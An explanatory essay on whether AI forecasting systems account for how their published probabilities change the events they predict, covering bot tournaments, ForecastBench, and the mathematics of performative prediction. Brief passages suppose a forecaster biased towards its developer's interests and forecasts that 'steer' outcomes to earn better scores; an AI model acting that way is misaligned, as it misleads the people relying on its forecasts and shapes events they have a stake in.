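# Do AI forecasters account for their own influence on the outcomes they predict?

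## AI forecasters and the ways they can affect what they predict

An AI forecaster is a language model, usually with search tools and a fixed research procedure, that gives probabilities for future events. For example, if someone asks whether a bill will pass by March, it might answer 30%. People judge these systems by a standard that comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who in the 1980s began collecting checkable predictions from political and economic experts and waiting for the results. Harford (2026) reports in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that the experts did hardly better than chance, but that Tetlock later described a small group of people with real skill, the "superforecasters". AI forecasters have now roughly caught up with them.

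Much of what AI forecasters predict depends on how people act, which forecasts can influence. If depositors believe a forecast that their bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. If a health ministry believes a forecast of an epidemic, it vaccinates people, and the epidemic may never come. Researchers call a prediction performative if it changes the probability of what it predicts. Human forecasts can also be performative, but expert panels are slow and expensive, which limits how many questions they can address. An AI forecast costs a few dollars and takes minutes, and any number of people can consult the same system on the same day. To be accurate, a forecaster therefore has to account for its own influence and that of the people who run it, at least where those effects are large enough to matter.

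### How an AI forecaster works

An AI forecaster is built on a general-purpose language model of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude. The developer is the company that trained the model. The operator is the person or firm that builds the forecaster on top of it and then publishes, sells or trades on the forecasts. The start-ups FutureSearch, Preseen and Mantic are operators, and OpenAI and Anthropic are developers. Google DeepMind and xAI are both, since they train models and also enter their own forecasting systems in public rankings. The distinction matters because a model's training text may include a good deal about its developer but nothing about the operator, which may be a small firm or a hobbyist.

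The simplest forecasters need little more than a prompt and some news. Metaculus, a website that hosts forecasting questions and tournaments, ran 65 such bots in early 2026, all with the same prompt. Each bot received a question, some background, the criteria for settling it, a news summary and the date. It then wrote down how much time was left, what would happen if nothing changed, one scenario that leads to No, one that leads to Yes, and finally a probability. The prompt frames the task as a job interview and includes a reminder that the world mostly changes slowly. It contains nothing about who will see the forecast or what they might do with it.

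Stronger systems also do research. GreeneiBot2, which won the spring 2026 Metaculus bot tournament in a field of 173, runs several research processes in parallel, takes screenshots of the web pages that will be used to settle the question, and combines the answers from repeated runs. De Neufville (2026), who works with Preseen, reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that the company's agent has read Ethiopian election results in Amharic and watched Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans.

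The blogger Scott Alexander tried FutureSearch's system in July 2026. Within two minutes it had read 16 websites and started three sub-agents, which are separate runs of a model that each do part of the research. After five minutes, and at a cost of $8, it returned a probability, its reasons and a list of 212 sources.

### Scores, and how the systems compare with people

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the result. The result counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it does not. If the true chance is 70%, a forecaster who says 70% has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. One who exaggerates to 90% has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, the same as a forecaster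 who always answers 50%. The Brier score is what statisticians call a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by stating their true beliefs. The calculation above holds only if the true chance stays at 70% whatever the forecaster announces.

Forecasters are hard to compare because they rarely answer the same questions, and some questions are much easier than others. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger describe how their benchmark, ForecastBench, adjusts scores for difficulty. In October 2025 they reported scores of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best language model, and extrapolated that the two scores would be equal around November 2026.

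The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, lists systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind as statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. By October, Harford gives the typical superforecaster 68.9, the best specialised AI 68.8 and an ordinary human 62.8, on an index where perfect foresight scores 100 and always answering 50% scores 50. The weakness in the comparison is that the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, on different questions. Good Judgment makes this objection in *Not So Fast*, calling the human baseline frozen. Good Judgment sells human superforecasts and has an interest in the answer, but the institute concedes that its extrapolation grows less reliable with time, and it planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

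Metaculus tournaments avoid this problem because bots and professional forecasters answer the same live questions in the same season. In the second quarter of 2025, a team of the ten best bots trailed a team of ten professionals by 20 points per question. The gap was 1.25 points in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a gap of 0.26 points for the summer, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). Individual professionals still took six of the top ten places that season, including the top four.

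Of the three start-ups' bots, Preseen's two came second and fifth in the spring bot tournament and Mantic's came fourth. FutureSearch finished 41st because it answered only 51 of the 297 questions; its average score per question would have put it in the top five. De Neufville reports that on 20 August, bots held five of the top ten places, including first, in the summer Metaculus Cup, a separate contest open to everyone.

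The best AI systems and the best human forecasters are now too close to separate on ordinary questions. Conditional forecasts give the probability of an outcome if some stated action or reaction takes place. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that, in a test about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on plain ones. The experts he spoke to in November expected gradual improvement but still ranked AI below top superforecasters on conditional questions. This is directly relevant to self-influence because working out the effect of one's own forecast means answering a conditional question about what will happen if people read it.

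### The forecast and the forecaster

A forecast can affect an event because people know the number. Even when nobody knows the number, the forecaster can affect the event through other things done by the system, the firm that runs it or the technology it belongs to. The influence of the forecast is the change in the event's chance that would result from changing only the announced probability, say from 10% to 40%, while the system and its operator stayed the same. The influence of the forecaster is the difference it would make if the system, and everything its operator did with it, had never existed, leaving out the effect of the announced number.

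AI forecasts can affect what they predict in four ways. The most familiar is that readers act on the forecast. A funder might see a low probability and give the money to something else, or a campaign might see a close race and send more volunteers. These reactions can push the outcome towards the forecast or away from it, and the two cases need different corrections. AI forecasts are easy to find. For example, Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) lists probabilities from Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch alongside those of experts and the Metaculus community. It also includes the systems' reasoning, and anyone can search it.

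An operator can also trade or plan on a private forecast. One founder told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, an exchange where people bet on events. He did not expect to repeat this, because his AI had already taken the easy money and competitors with similar systems were arriving. That suggests the trades moved prices. Profits on an election market show that the forecasts beat the market price, but they don't show whether the trades affected the election. When the question is about a price, however, trading can change the outcome directly. ForecastBench draws some of its questions from stock market data, and a large enough trade in a stock changes the price that settles the question. Planning may matter more than trading in the long run, because a company that cancels a product when its own forecaster predicts failure has determined the outcome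 itself.

Other forecasters may also treat a published forecast as evidence. Bastani and colleagues found that several models copied current market forecasts when these were included in the prompt. GPT-4.5's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with the market figures, and 26 of its 122 answers matched them exactly. The copied numbers came from betting markets and forecasting sites, so this is evidence that models rely on forecasts they see, but only indirect evidence that they would rely on one another's. The inference is a small one, though, because a system with a search tool can find a rival's published probability, or its own from last month, and count it as new support. Metaculus hides its professionals' forecasts from the bots for this reason. Such copying can increase the apparent agreement among forecasters without affecting the event, and readers may then give that agreement more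 weight than it deserves.

The last route does not depend on the probability the forecaster gives. AI systems in general change the world that the forecaster is predicting by speeding up research, changing what companies can build and doing some of the work that decides whether a deadline is met. An AI forecaster is part of that technology and often shares a base model with those systems. There are signs that forecasters underrate the technology. As an example, Alexander says that in the summer of 2026 top human and AI superforecasters saw only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, within the year. This is weak evidence that AI forecasters overlook their own influence, because human forecasters made the same error without leaving themselves out. Both may have misjudged a fast-moving field. Events given a 5% chance also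 happen occasionally, though Alexander describes the underestimates as a yearly pattern.

### Colds and a treaty

Two forecasts that Alexander obtained in July 2026 show how hard it can be to tell what a forecaster has counted.

One question was about a new philanthropic project to end respiratory infections such as the common cold. Alexander asked how likely it was that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. FutureSearch's system gave 7%, Preseen's gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10%, depending on how an ambiguity in the wording was read. FutureSearch's system listed its reasons: more than 200 viruses cause colds, the project's budget and timetable look tight, few people will use a nasal spray every day to avoid a mild illness, and nobody measures colds well enough to confirm a halving. It concluded that success "without transformative AI acceleration"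 would be extraordinarily difficult.

That phrase can mean two things. The 7% may assume that no such acceleration occurs, in which case it is a conditional forecast and the answer to Alexander's question should be higher. Or it may cover every possibility, with a good part of it coming from futures in which AI transforms medicine. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 20% chance of transformative acceleration and a 30% chance of halving colds if it occurs. On the first reading, the overall probability is 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 7% = 11.6%. On the second, the acceleration scenarios supply 6 of the 7 percentage points, and the chance of halving colds without acceleration is only about 1.3%. The wording fits both readings, so we can't tell from it whether the system left out AI's own contribution. An operator could find out by asking for the probability of acceleration and the probabilities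 of halving colds with and without it.

Readers of the forecast can also affect the outcome. Whether colds decline depends on people buying sprays and landlords fitting air cleaners, and both may depend on whether they expect the effort to work. The system's stated reasons include nothing about how a published 7% forecast would affect these people. Ignoring this is probably fine for a single forecast on a blog.

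Alexander asked for the probability that the United States and China would agree to slow down AI, with the agreement enforced by cryptographic checks on what data centres are doing. FutureSearch's system gave 1% and Preseen's gave 2.2%. This forecast had a more consequential reader, because Alexander belongs to the movement that is working for such a treaty and has recently put much of its money and energy into it. He admitted that the number alarmed him somewhat, but he kept his hopes because he thought the question lay outside what these systems are good at.

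The forecast reached one of the people whose efforts help decide the outcome, but as far as anyone can tell, it changed nothing. A forecast with more authority could have discouraged donors or persuaded the campaign's members to try harder. Halving the campaign's chances would be a disaster for it but would barely affect the forecast's Brier score. Suppose that announcing a 1% chance discouraged enough people to lower the true chance to 0.5%. The expected penalty for the error would be the square of the gap, 0.005² = 0.000025, which is 1/800 of the difference between superforecasters and the best model in October 2025.

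### What it means to leave oneself out

A forecaster leaves itself out when reactions to its forecast, its operator, or the wider spread of AI affect the outcome, but it gives the probability that would be right if they didn't. This failing is easy to confuse with two others.

A forecaster's self-knowledge is separate from whether it accounts for its own influence. A system might correctly state which firm runs it, which company trained its base model and how many people read its forecasts, and still give a treaty a 1% chance without considering how that forecast might affect the treaty's campaigners. A model that doesn't know its own identity may still produce a forecast that allows for readers' reactions, because its operator described the audience in the prompt or corrected the forecast afterwards.

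The other is favouritism, where the forecast is biased towards whatever suits the forecaster, its developer or its operator. Harford raises this sort of worry when he points out that predictions are often attempts to shape the future, and that some of the world's most powerful companies control the systems now making them. A treaty to slow AI, for example, would constrain the developers. If training had biased a model against such a treaty, it might underestimate the treaty's chances even after accounting for its forecast's effect on every reader. An impartial model could still fail to account for that effect.

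To find out whether an AI forecaster accounts for its own influence, a tester has to change the information the system has about its audience, its operator's plans or the use of AI in the matter at hand, while keeping the other evidence the same. The tester then compares the change in the forecast with the change in the event's actual probability. Sometimes the forecast should not change at all. For example, a forecast of tomorrow's rainfall has no effect on the rain, so the system is right to leave itself out of it.

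## Working out the correct forecast when the forecast changes the outcome

When people react to a forecast, the correct number depends partly on which number the forecaster announces. There is usually still a forecast that will be correct after people react to it, and in simple cases one line of algebra is enough to find it.

### The response function and the fixed point

Suppose a campaign wants to get a bill through parliament, and the bill has a 20% chance if nobody publishes a forecast. Supporters work harder when they think they can win, so a higher forecast improves the bill's chances. The response function, written f(p), gives the event's probability once someone has announced the forecast p. For this campaign, let it be

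f(p) = 0.20 + 0.50p.

This has the general form f(p) = a + bp. The number a is the event's probability when the announcement has no effect. It includes everything else that matters, such as the operator's own plans and trades. The number b is the feedback strength, which is how much the event's probability moves per unit of change in the announced forecast. Here b is 0.50, so raising the forecast by 10 percentage points raises the bill's chance by 5. (The formula treats an announcement of 0% like silence. Real campaigners would probably take it worse than that.)

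If a forecaster ignores its own influence and announces 0.20, the bill's chance of passing becomes 0.20 + 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.30. The omission error is the difference between a forecast made as if nobody would react and the event's probability after the announcement, which here is 0.10. Announcing 0.30 instead would still be too low, because the higher forecast would encourage supporters further and raise the chance to 0.35.

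The forecaster needs a number that is still correct after it is announced. Such a number is a fixed point of the response function, where f(p) = p. For the bill, p = 0.20 + 0.50p, which gives p = 0.40. In general, if f(p) = a + bp, the fixed point is a/(1 − b). If the forecaster keeps its forecast private, the right answer is 0.20. Both numbers can be correct on the same evidence, so a tester has to know who will see the forecast.

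A forecast can also make its outcome less likely. Suppose a measles outbreak has a 60% chance if nobody forecasts it, and a higher forecast persuades more parents to vaccinate their children, so that f(p) = 0.60 − 0.50p. A forecaster that ignores its own influence announces 0.60, and the chance of an outbreak falls to 0.30. People call such forecasts self-defeating, but they can still be correct. The correct public forecast is just lower than the private one, in this case the fixed point 0.60/1.50 = 0.40 rather than 0.60.

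*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives medical examples of both kinds. A high predicted risk that a patient will return to hospital can prompt follow-up care that keeps the patient at home. A high predicted risk of death can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies.

### Repeated correction

A forecaster can also approach the fixed point in steps, each time announcing the probability that resulted from its previous announcement.

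| Announcement | Bill: f(p) = 0.20 + 0.50p | Outbreak: f(p) = 0.60 − 0.50p |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Second | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Third | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Fourth | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Fifth | 0.3875 | 0.4125 |
| Fixed point | 0.40 | 0.40 |

In both columns, each step halves the distance to 0.40, though the outbreak forecasts alternate above and below it. If p* is the fixed point, then f(p) − p* = b(p − p*), so each correction multiplies the gap p − p* by b. The forecasts converge to p* when b is between −1 and 1. With f(p) = 1 − p, where b is −1, a forecaster that starts at 0.20 goes to 0.80, then back to 0.20, and never reaches the fixed point at 0.50.

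A forecaster that knows the response function can work through all the rounds of revision before publishing a forecast. This is probably wiser than publishing each revision, because readers who see the forecast change every day may start responding to it differently.

Rochberg (1967), in *Some Comments on the Problem of Self-Affecting Predictions*, suggested treating chains of reactions as a power series. For example, suppose a president predicts a sharp fall in the stock market. Some investors sell because they believe the president, others sell because they expect the first group to sell, and so on without end. An endless chain can still have a finite total. For the bill, the first forecast plus its corrections is 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.025 + … = 0.40.

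The forecaster should therefore correct the forecast by the omission error divided by 1 − b, rather than by the omission error itself. For the bill, the error is 0.10, but the forecast has to move by 0.20. For the outbreak, the error is 0.30, but the forecast has to move by only 0.20.

If a forecaster greatly overestimates the feedback strength b, correcting for its influence can be worse than ignoring it. Suppose the forecaster believes that b is 0.50, but b is really 0.25 because few supporters read forecasts. It announces 0.40, and the bill's chance becomes 0.20 + 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.30, an error of 0.10. If it had ignored its own influence and announced 0.20, the chance would have been 0.25 and the error only 0.05.

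### Why a correct public forecast usually exists

Economists and sociologists worried about this problem long before AI forecasters existed. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace it to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any economic forecast with enough authority would cause economic activity that invalidated it. He concluded that economic theory and statistics alone could not make such forecasting work.

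Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, described the opposite case. He defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as an initially false description of a situation that leads people to act in a way that makes the description true. In his parable, set in 1932, a false rumour of insolvency causes a bank run that ruins a sound bank. He contrasted this with astronomy, where predicting the return of Halley's comet does not affect its orbit. In a footnote, he mentions the "suicidal prophecy", which changes behaviour so that it fails to come true.

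Merton also noticed that the prophet will cite the bank's failure as proof of having been right all along. This is a problem for anyone who judges forecasters by their record. A forecast of 40% for the bill is well calibrated once it is public, but the record doesn't show that half of that probability came from the forecast itself.

Two papers from 1954 answered Morgenstern. Herbert Simon wrote about election forecasts, where voters may join the leading side (a bandwagon effect) or rally to the trailing side (an underdog effect). Grunberg and Modigliani wrote about market prices in *The Predictability of Social Events*. Both papers showed that a public prediction could come true even though people react to it, if their response is continuous, meaning that it has no jumps.

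For a single probability, the proof uses the gap f(p) − p. When p is 0, the gap is f(0), which cannot be negative because it is a probability. When p is 1, the gap is f(1) − 1, which cannot be positive. If f has no jumps, the gap must be zero for some p from 0 to 1, and at that point f(p) = p. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner make the same argument by pointing out that nobody can draw a line from the left side of a square to the right side without touching the diagonal or lifting the pencil. For several quantities at once, such as the vote shares of several candidates, the result follows from Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which generalises this argument.

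In their conclusion, which Rochberg quotes at length, Grunberg and Modigliani write that correct public prediction is possible if correct private prediction is, and that they do not address whether private prediction is possible. They also note that continuity is sufficient but not necessary.

A forecaster may be unable to find a fixed point even when one exists. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, objects that the forecaster in the 1954 model must know the whole response function, including how much people believe the forecast. A different level of belief gives a different fixed point, as it did with the bill's supporters when b turned out to be 0.25.

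In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) modeled a whole economy under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even when the economy is otherwise well behaved, unless the prediction draws on a very narrow class of data. The 1954 result holds for one probability and a continuous response, but it doesn't cover every public forecast.

### When no announced probability is correct

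Suppose a health ministry prevents an outbreak whenever the announced forecast is above 50%, and the outbreak otherwise has a 90% chance of happening. Any forecast of 50% or less is then too low, and any higher forecast is too high because the ministry will prevent the outbreak. No announced probability is correct, however much the forecaster knows about the ministry and the disease.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a more extreme version, in which the event is certain if the forecast is below 1/2 and impossible otherwise. A forecaster that keeps revising its forecast to match the resulting probability alternates between 1 and 0 forever.

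Only downward jumps cause this trouble. If f jumps upwards, its graph still has to come down to the diagonal somewhere else, which gives a fixed point. If f jumps down across the diagonal, some forecast close to the jump will be wrong by no more than about half the jump's height. Simon's proof assumes that vote totals respond continuously to the forecast, which they can't do because votes come in whole numbers, but a jump of one vote in a million leaves an error too small to matter.

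Large jumps in the response to a forecast are most likely when one powerful reader follows a rule. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, mentions school counsellors who give extra attention to students whose predicted chances fall below a cut-off. The total response of a large audience changes gradually because its members have different thresholds.

Uncertainty about the threshold also smooths the response from the forecaster's point of view. If the forecaster knows only that the ministry's threshold is somewhere between 0.40 and 0.60, with every value equally likely, the fixed point is about 0.491, where the ministry acts with probability 0.455 and the outbreak's probability is 0.90 × 0.545. Repeated correction would not find it, because near the fixed point the outbreak's probability falls by 4.5 points for every point added to the forecast.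 A forecast that starts at 0.90 would move to 0, then back to 0.90, and keep alternating.

### When several forecasts are correct

Merton's bank shows a different difficulty. Suppose the bank has a 10% chance of failing if the announced forecast is 0.30 or less. Above 0.30, depositors start to withdraw their money, and the chance of failure rises steadily, following f(p) = 0.10 + 2(p − 0.30), until it reaches 90% at a forecast of 0.70. It stays at 90% for all higher forecasts.

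This response is continuous, and it has three fixed points: 0.10, 0.50 and 0.90. A forecaster that announces 0.10 is right, and so is one that announces 0.90 about the same bank on the same day. Repeated correction can end at different fixed points depending on where it starts. From 0.45 it goes to 0.40, 0.30 and then 0.10, while from 0.55 it goes to 0.60, 0.70 and then 0.90.

The forecaster can't use accuracy to choose between these forecasts. If it announced 10% for each of a thousand such banks, about a hundred would fail, and if it announced 90% for each, about nine hundred would. Its record would be equally well calibrated in both cases, and the expected Brier score would be 0.09 in both. The choice needs some other standard, such as which forecast is better for the depositors or which is closest to the one that would be right if nobody reacted. If the operator hasn't chosen a standard,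 the bank's fate may depend on the number from which the system happened to start its reasoning.

Palacio-Vera's model helps identify where this is likely. It has "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, like depositors in a bank run, and "hermits", who do the opposite, like drivers avoiding a traffic jam. When a large share of the group are hermits, the model settles into a single stable outcome, and a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster doesn't know how much people believe it. When everyone is a tracker, the forecaster's main problem is credibility. If everyone believes a public forecast completely, it can be correct even where no private forecast could be, because announcing it coordinates people.

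### A small error and a distant fixed point

A forecast can be very close to right even when the nearest fixed point is far away. In a thought experiment from the AI alignment literature, a rich donor has written a cheque for £1,000,000 and is willing to give up to £2,000,000. The donor asks the recipient to predict the donation, then replaces the cheque with one for £1 less than the prediction. A prediction of £1,000,000 would be off by only £1, but the only accurate prediction is £0, because the donor can't give less than nothing. If the donor instead gave £1 more than predicted, the only accurate prediction would be £2,000,000.

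A recipient who ignores the donor's perverse reaction predicts £1,000,000, receives £999,999 and is wrong by £1, while one who insists on being exactly right receives nothing. The accurate prediction depends only on that reaction and the limits of the donor's generosity, not on the original size of the cheque.

Few donors behave like this, but the same thing happens in a milder form whenever the feedback strength is close to 1. Take f(p) = 0.02 + 0.95p. A forecaster that ignores its own influence announces 0.02, and the event's probability becomes 0.039, so the omission error is only 0.019. Someone who measured only that error would think the forecaster's influence was trivial, but the fixed point is 0.02/0.05 = 0.40, twenty times the original forecast. If the feedback strength were 0.90 instead of 0.95, the fixed point would be 0.20, so a small mistake about the feedback strength changes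 the answer a great deal. The case for announcing the fixed point is therefore much weaker here than it was for the bill.

### Stable and optimal models

The 1954 papers dealt with one public forecast at a time. Perdomo and colleagues extended the idea to machine learning models that make predictions about many people, such as a bank's model of which borrowers will default. If the model rates an applicant as risky, the bank charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

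A model has parameters, written θ, which are the numbers that training adjusts. The usual theory assumes that the data come from a fixed distribution, whatever the model predicts. Perdomo and colleagues replace this with a distribution map D(θ), which gives the distribution of cases and outcomes that results from using the model with parameters θ. A loss function ℓ(Z; θ) measures how badly the model does on a case Z; the Brier score is one example. The performative risk is the model's expected loss on the data that result from its own use:

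PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ).

A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk of all the available models:

θ_PO = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ).

A performatively stable model is the best one for the data that it produces:

θ_PS = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ_PS).

The formulas differ only in the final bracket. An operator can check whether a model is stable by collecting data while it is in use and looking for another model that would have done better on those data. To check whether it is optimal, the operator has to know what data every other model would have produced. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains that this makes optimal models harder to find and certify.

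The bill fits this framework if θ is the announced probability p and the outcome is a coin toss with probability f(p). Under the Brier score, the best forecast for a coin is its true probability, so the stable forecast is the fixed point, 0.40. The optimal forecast in this example is 0, which has the lowest expected Brier score.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. A feature X is either +1 or −1, and the model's forecast of the probability of heads is 1/2 + θX. The true probability is 1/2 + μX + εθX, where μ is the feature's ordinary predictive value and ε is the strength of the model's influence. Under squared loss, θ is μ for a model fitted without accounting for its influence, μ/(1 − ε) for the stable model, and μ/(1 − 2ε) for the optimal one.

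Suppose μ = 0.10, ε = 0.20 and X = +1. The model that leaves out its own influence forecasts a 60% chance of heads, and the actual chance becomes 62%. The stable model forecasts 62.5%, and the actual chance is also 62.5%. The optimal model forecasts 66.7%, although the actual chance is then only 63.3%. Its forecast moves the chance of heads further from 50%, which makes the outcome easier to predict and outweighs the small error. Minimising performative risk can therefore produce an incorrect probability, so a test of whether a forecaster accounts for its own influence should compare its forecast with the stable one.

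Perdomo and colleagues also studied a version of repeated correction in which the operator deploys a model, collects the resulting data, trains the best model for those data and repeats. They proved that this process converges to a single stable model if the loss function is smooth and strongly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped) and the data do not shift too much when the model changes. The last condition is ε < γ/β, where β measures the loss function's smoothness, γ its curvature and ε the largest shift in the data per unit of change in θ. Each round then multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. For the bill under the Brier score, β and γ are both 2 and ε is 0.50, so the distance at least halves each round, which agrees with the table above.

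Perdomo and colleagues proved that stable and optimal models are close to each other when the model's influence is weak and the loss function meets certain technical conditions. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) showed that a stable model can have the highest performative risk of any available model, even when its influence is small.

The framework also assumes that using the same model always produces the same data. That may be reasonable for thousands of loan applications a month, but it is a poor fit for a single forecast about a treaty. Nobody can rerun the negotiations with a revised forecast, and the campaigners will remember the first forecast.

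### Accurate predictions on average

In a 2025 paper at the machine learning conference ICML, Perdomo proved that social events can always be predicted accurately and efficiently, however people react. The proof does not assume continuity. The paper uses "accurate" in a particular sense, so its result is consistent with the health ministry example, where no forecast was correct.

That sense is multicalibration. Let x be what the forecaster knows about a case, p its forecast and y the outcome. A test is a function c(x, p) that sets how much weight each case gets. For example, a test might count only the cases from one city. The forecaster passes if the average of c(x, p)(y − p) is close to zero for every test in a chosen collection. If the only test weights all cases equally, the forecaster passes when its average forecast is close to the average outcome. A richer collection also requires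 this within many groups of cases.

The forecaster learns by practice. In each round, an algorithm chooses a prediction rule, announces a forecast and sees the outcome that follows. Existing algorithms keep the average errors small even against an opponent who sees each forecast before choosing the outcome, so they also work for a population that merely reacts to forecasts. After n rounds, the final forecaster picks one of the n rules at random each time it makes a prediction. Its error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving the error takes four times as many rounds. A bank or a school district can use this method because it makes many similar forecasts, but a forecaster with a single question about a treaty has no rounds to practise on.

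A forecaster can get around the missing fixed point by choosing its forecast at random. In the ministry example, suppose it announces 50.0% about 56% of the time and 50.1% otherwise. After an announcement of 50.0%, the ministry does nothing and an outbreak has a 90% chance of happening. After 50.1%, the ministry acts and there is no outbreak. Overall, outbreaks happen about half the time and the average forecast is about 50%, so the forecaster passes a test that compares the two. It would also pass any test whose weights change gradually with the forecast, provided the two announcements are close enough together. Yet every forecast is wrong by at least 40 percentage points. A reader who knew the ministry's rule could predict outcomes far better by checking which of the two numbers was announced than by treating that number as the probability of an outbreak.

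Perdomo calls many such predictions undesirable and uses a milder example to explain why. The event's probability is 0.01 above the forecast if the forecast is 0.50 or less, and 0.01 below it otherwise. No single forecast is correct, but a random mixture of 0.50 and a number just above it is accurate on average. The mixture's expected squared error is about 0.25, the same as always forecasting 0.50 and essentially the worst possible here. A forecast of 0 would have an expected squared error of 0.01, because the event would then happen only 1% of the time.

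Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this second way of reducing error "steering", as opposed to "learning". Perdomo's criticism is convincing if the aim is to minimize prediction error, but less convincing for people with a stake in the event. If the event were the passage of their bill, the forecast with the excellent score would cut the bill's chance of passing from about 50% to 1%.

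## Measuring how far forecasts move outcomes

If nobody reacts to a forecast, the forecaster loses no accuracy by ignoring its own influence, so a tester should measure the feedback strength b before treating the omission as a fault. Suppose an event has a 50% chance if nobody announces a forecast, and announcing a probability p changes that chance to f(p) = 0.50 + bp. If b is 0.02, announcing 50% raises the chance to 51%, and the error adds only 0.01² = 0.0001 to the expected Brier score. For the omission to add 0.020, the gap between superforecasters and the best model in October 2025, b would have to be about 0.28.

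Hardly anyone has measured b itself. Researchers usually measure one step between the forecast and the outcome, such as whether people believe the forecast or whether they change what they do.

### Ways to estimate the feedback strength

Researchers can't estimate b from a forecaster's track record, because forecasts that helped cause events can be as well calibrated as forecasts that predicted them without influencing them. To measure b, researchers have to change the forecast without changing anything else that affects the event.

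The most direct method is to publish some forecasts and withhold others at random. An operator could forecast thousands of local elections, toss a coin for each to decide whether to publish, and compare the results. The difficulty is that an 80% chance of detecting a 2-percentage-point effect on events close to 50:50 requires about 9,800 events in each group. Recording a private forecast for every event first would reduce that number, because the operator could compare each result with its forecast. If the private forecasts had a Brier score of 0.10, about 3,900 events per group would be enough. The operator should also analyse high and low forecasts separately, since encouraging and discouraging forecasts may have opposite effects that cancel out when averaged.

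This experiment measures the effect of announcing a forecast rather than none. To estimate b, the operator also has to announce different numbers for similar events, and announcing numbers it doesn't believe would be dishonest. Repeated runs of the same AI forecaster give slightly different answers, so the operator can partly avoid this problem by publishing one of them at random. But the differences are small, and if their standard deviation is 3 points, detecting a feedback strength of 0.10 would take about 87,000 events. The method is more practical for things that respond quickly and often, such as market prices.

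Researchers therefore tend to randomise people instead of events, showing a forecast to some and not to others. A few thousand participants are enough, but the result describes only individual beliefs or choices. To estimate b from this, researchers also need to estimate how many people see the forecast and how much their choices affect the outcome.

An accidental change in a forecast can provide a natural experiment. On the night of the 2018 US midterm elections, the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight misread partial vote counts and briefly gave the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the House of Representatives. *Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2020) reports that the Republicans' odds on the betting site PredictIt then rose above 50% and yields on US government bonds rose by 0.02 to 0.04 percentage points. The forecast probably moved both prices, although traders could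 see the same early vote counts and may have made the same mistake independently. The forecast didn't change the election result, and the Republicans lost the House.

Timing can also provide a natural experiment. Westwood and colleagues cite a study of French overseas territories, where turnout was 12 percentage points lower when people voted after exit polls had come out. An exit poll leaves much less doubt about the winner than a forecast made weeks earlier, so the forecast should have a smaller effect.

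### Election forecasts and turnout

Forecasts change what voters expect. *The Effects of Forecasts on the Accuracy and Precision of Expectations* (Barnfield, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,934 people just before the 2022 French presidential election, which randomly showed or withheld The Economist's forecast. Those who saw only the projected vote shares lowered their estimates of Emmanuel Macron's share by nearly 5 points, which brought them closer to the result. Those who saw only his probability of reaching the second round raised their estimates by about as much, which took them further from the result. When people saw both, the effects cancelled out. A forecast's effect can therefore depend on its format, and AI forecasters usually publish probabilities.

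Westwood and colleagues tested whether such beliefs affect behaviour. They had 1,171 people play five rounds of a voting game. Each player started with $15, belonged to one of two teams, and could pay $1 to vote for that team. Players gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it lost. Before players decided whether to vote, the researchers showed them a projected vote share and a probability of winning, both set at random. Compared with a 50% chance of winning, voting fell by 3.4 percentage points when one team had a 70% chance and by 6.9 points when it had a 90% chance. The projected vote share had no detectable effect.

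Lower turnout doesn't necessarily change who wins. In the game, Westwood and colleagues found no sign that the leading team's players reacted differently from the trailing team's. They argue that forecasts may affect the two sides less evenly in real elections, because the audience for forecasts in 2016 leaned towards the Democrats, whose candidate was ahead.

For a rough estimate of the effect, suppose that 51% of people support a candidate, that 60% of each side normally vote, and that announcing a 70% chance of victory instead of 50% lowers turnout by 3.4 points among those who react. In the hypothetical race that Westwood and colleagues used in a separate survey, 55% of the vote corresponded to an 87% chance of winning. This implies that, near an even split, each additional point of the vote raised the chance of winning by about 9 points.

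| Who reacts to the forecast | Candidate's vote | Change in chance of winning | Feedback strength b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 51.0% | 0 | 0 |
| One in ten of the candidate's supporters | 50.9% | −1.2 points | −0.06 |
| All of the candidate's supporters, and nobody else | 49.5% | −13 points | −0.65 |

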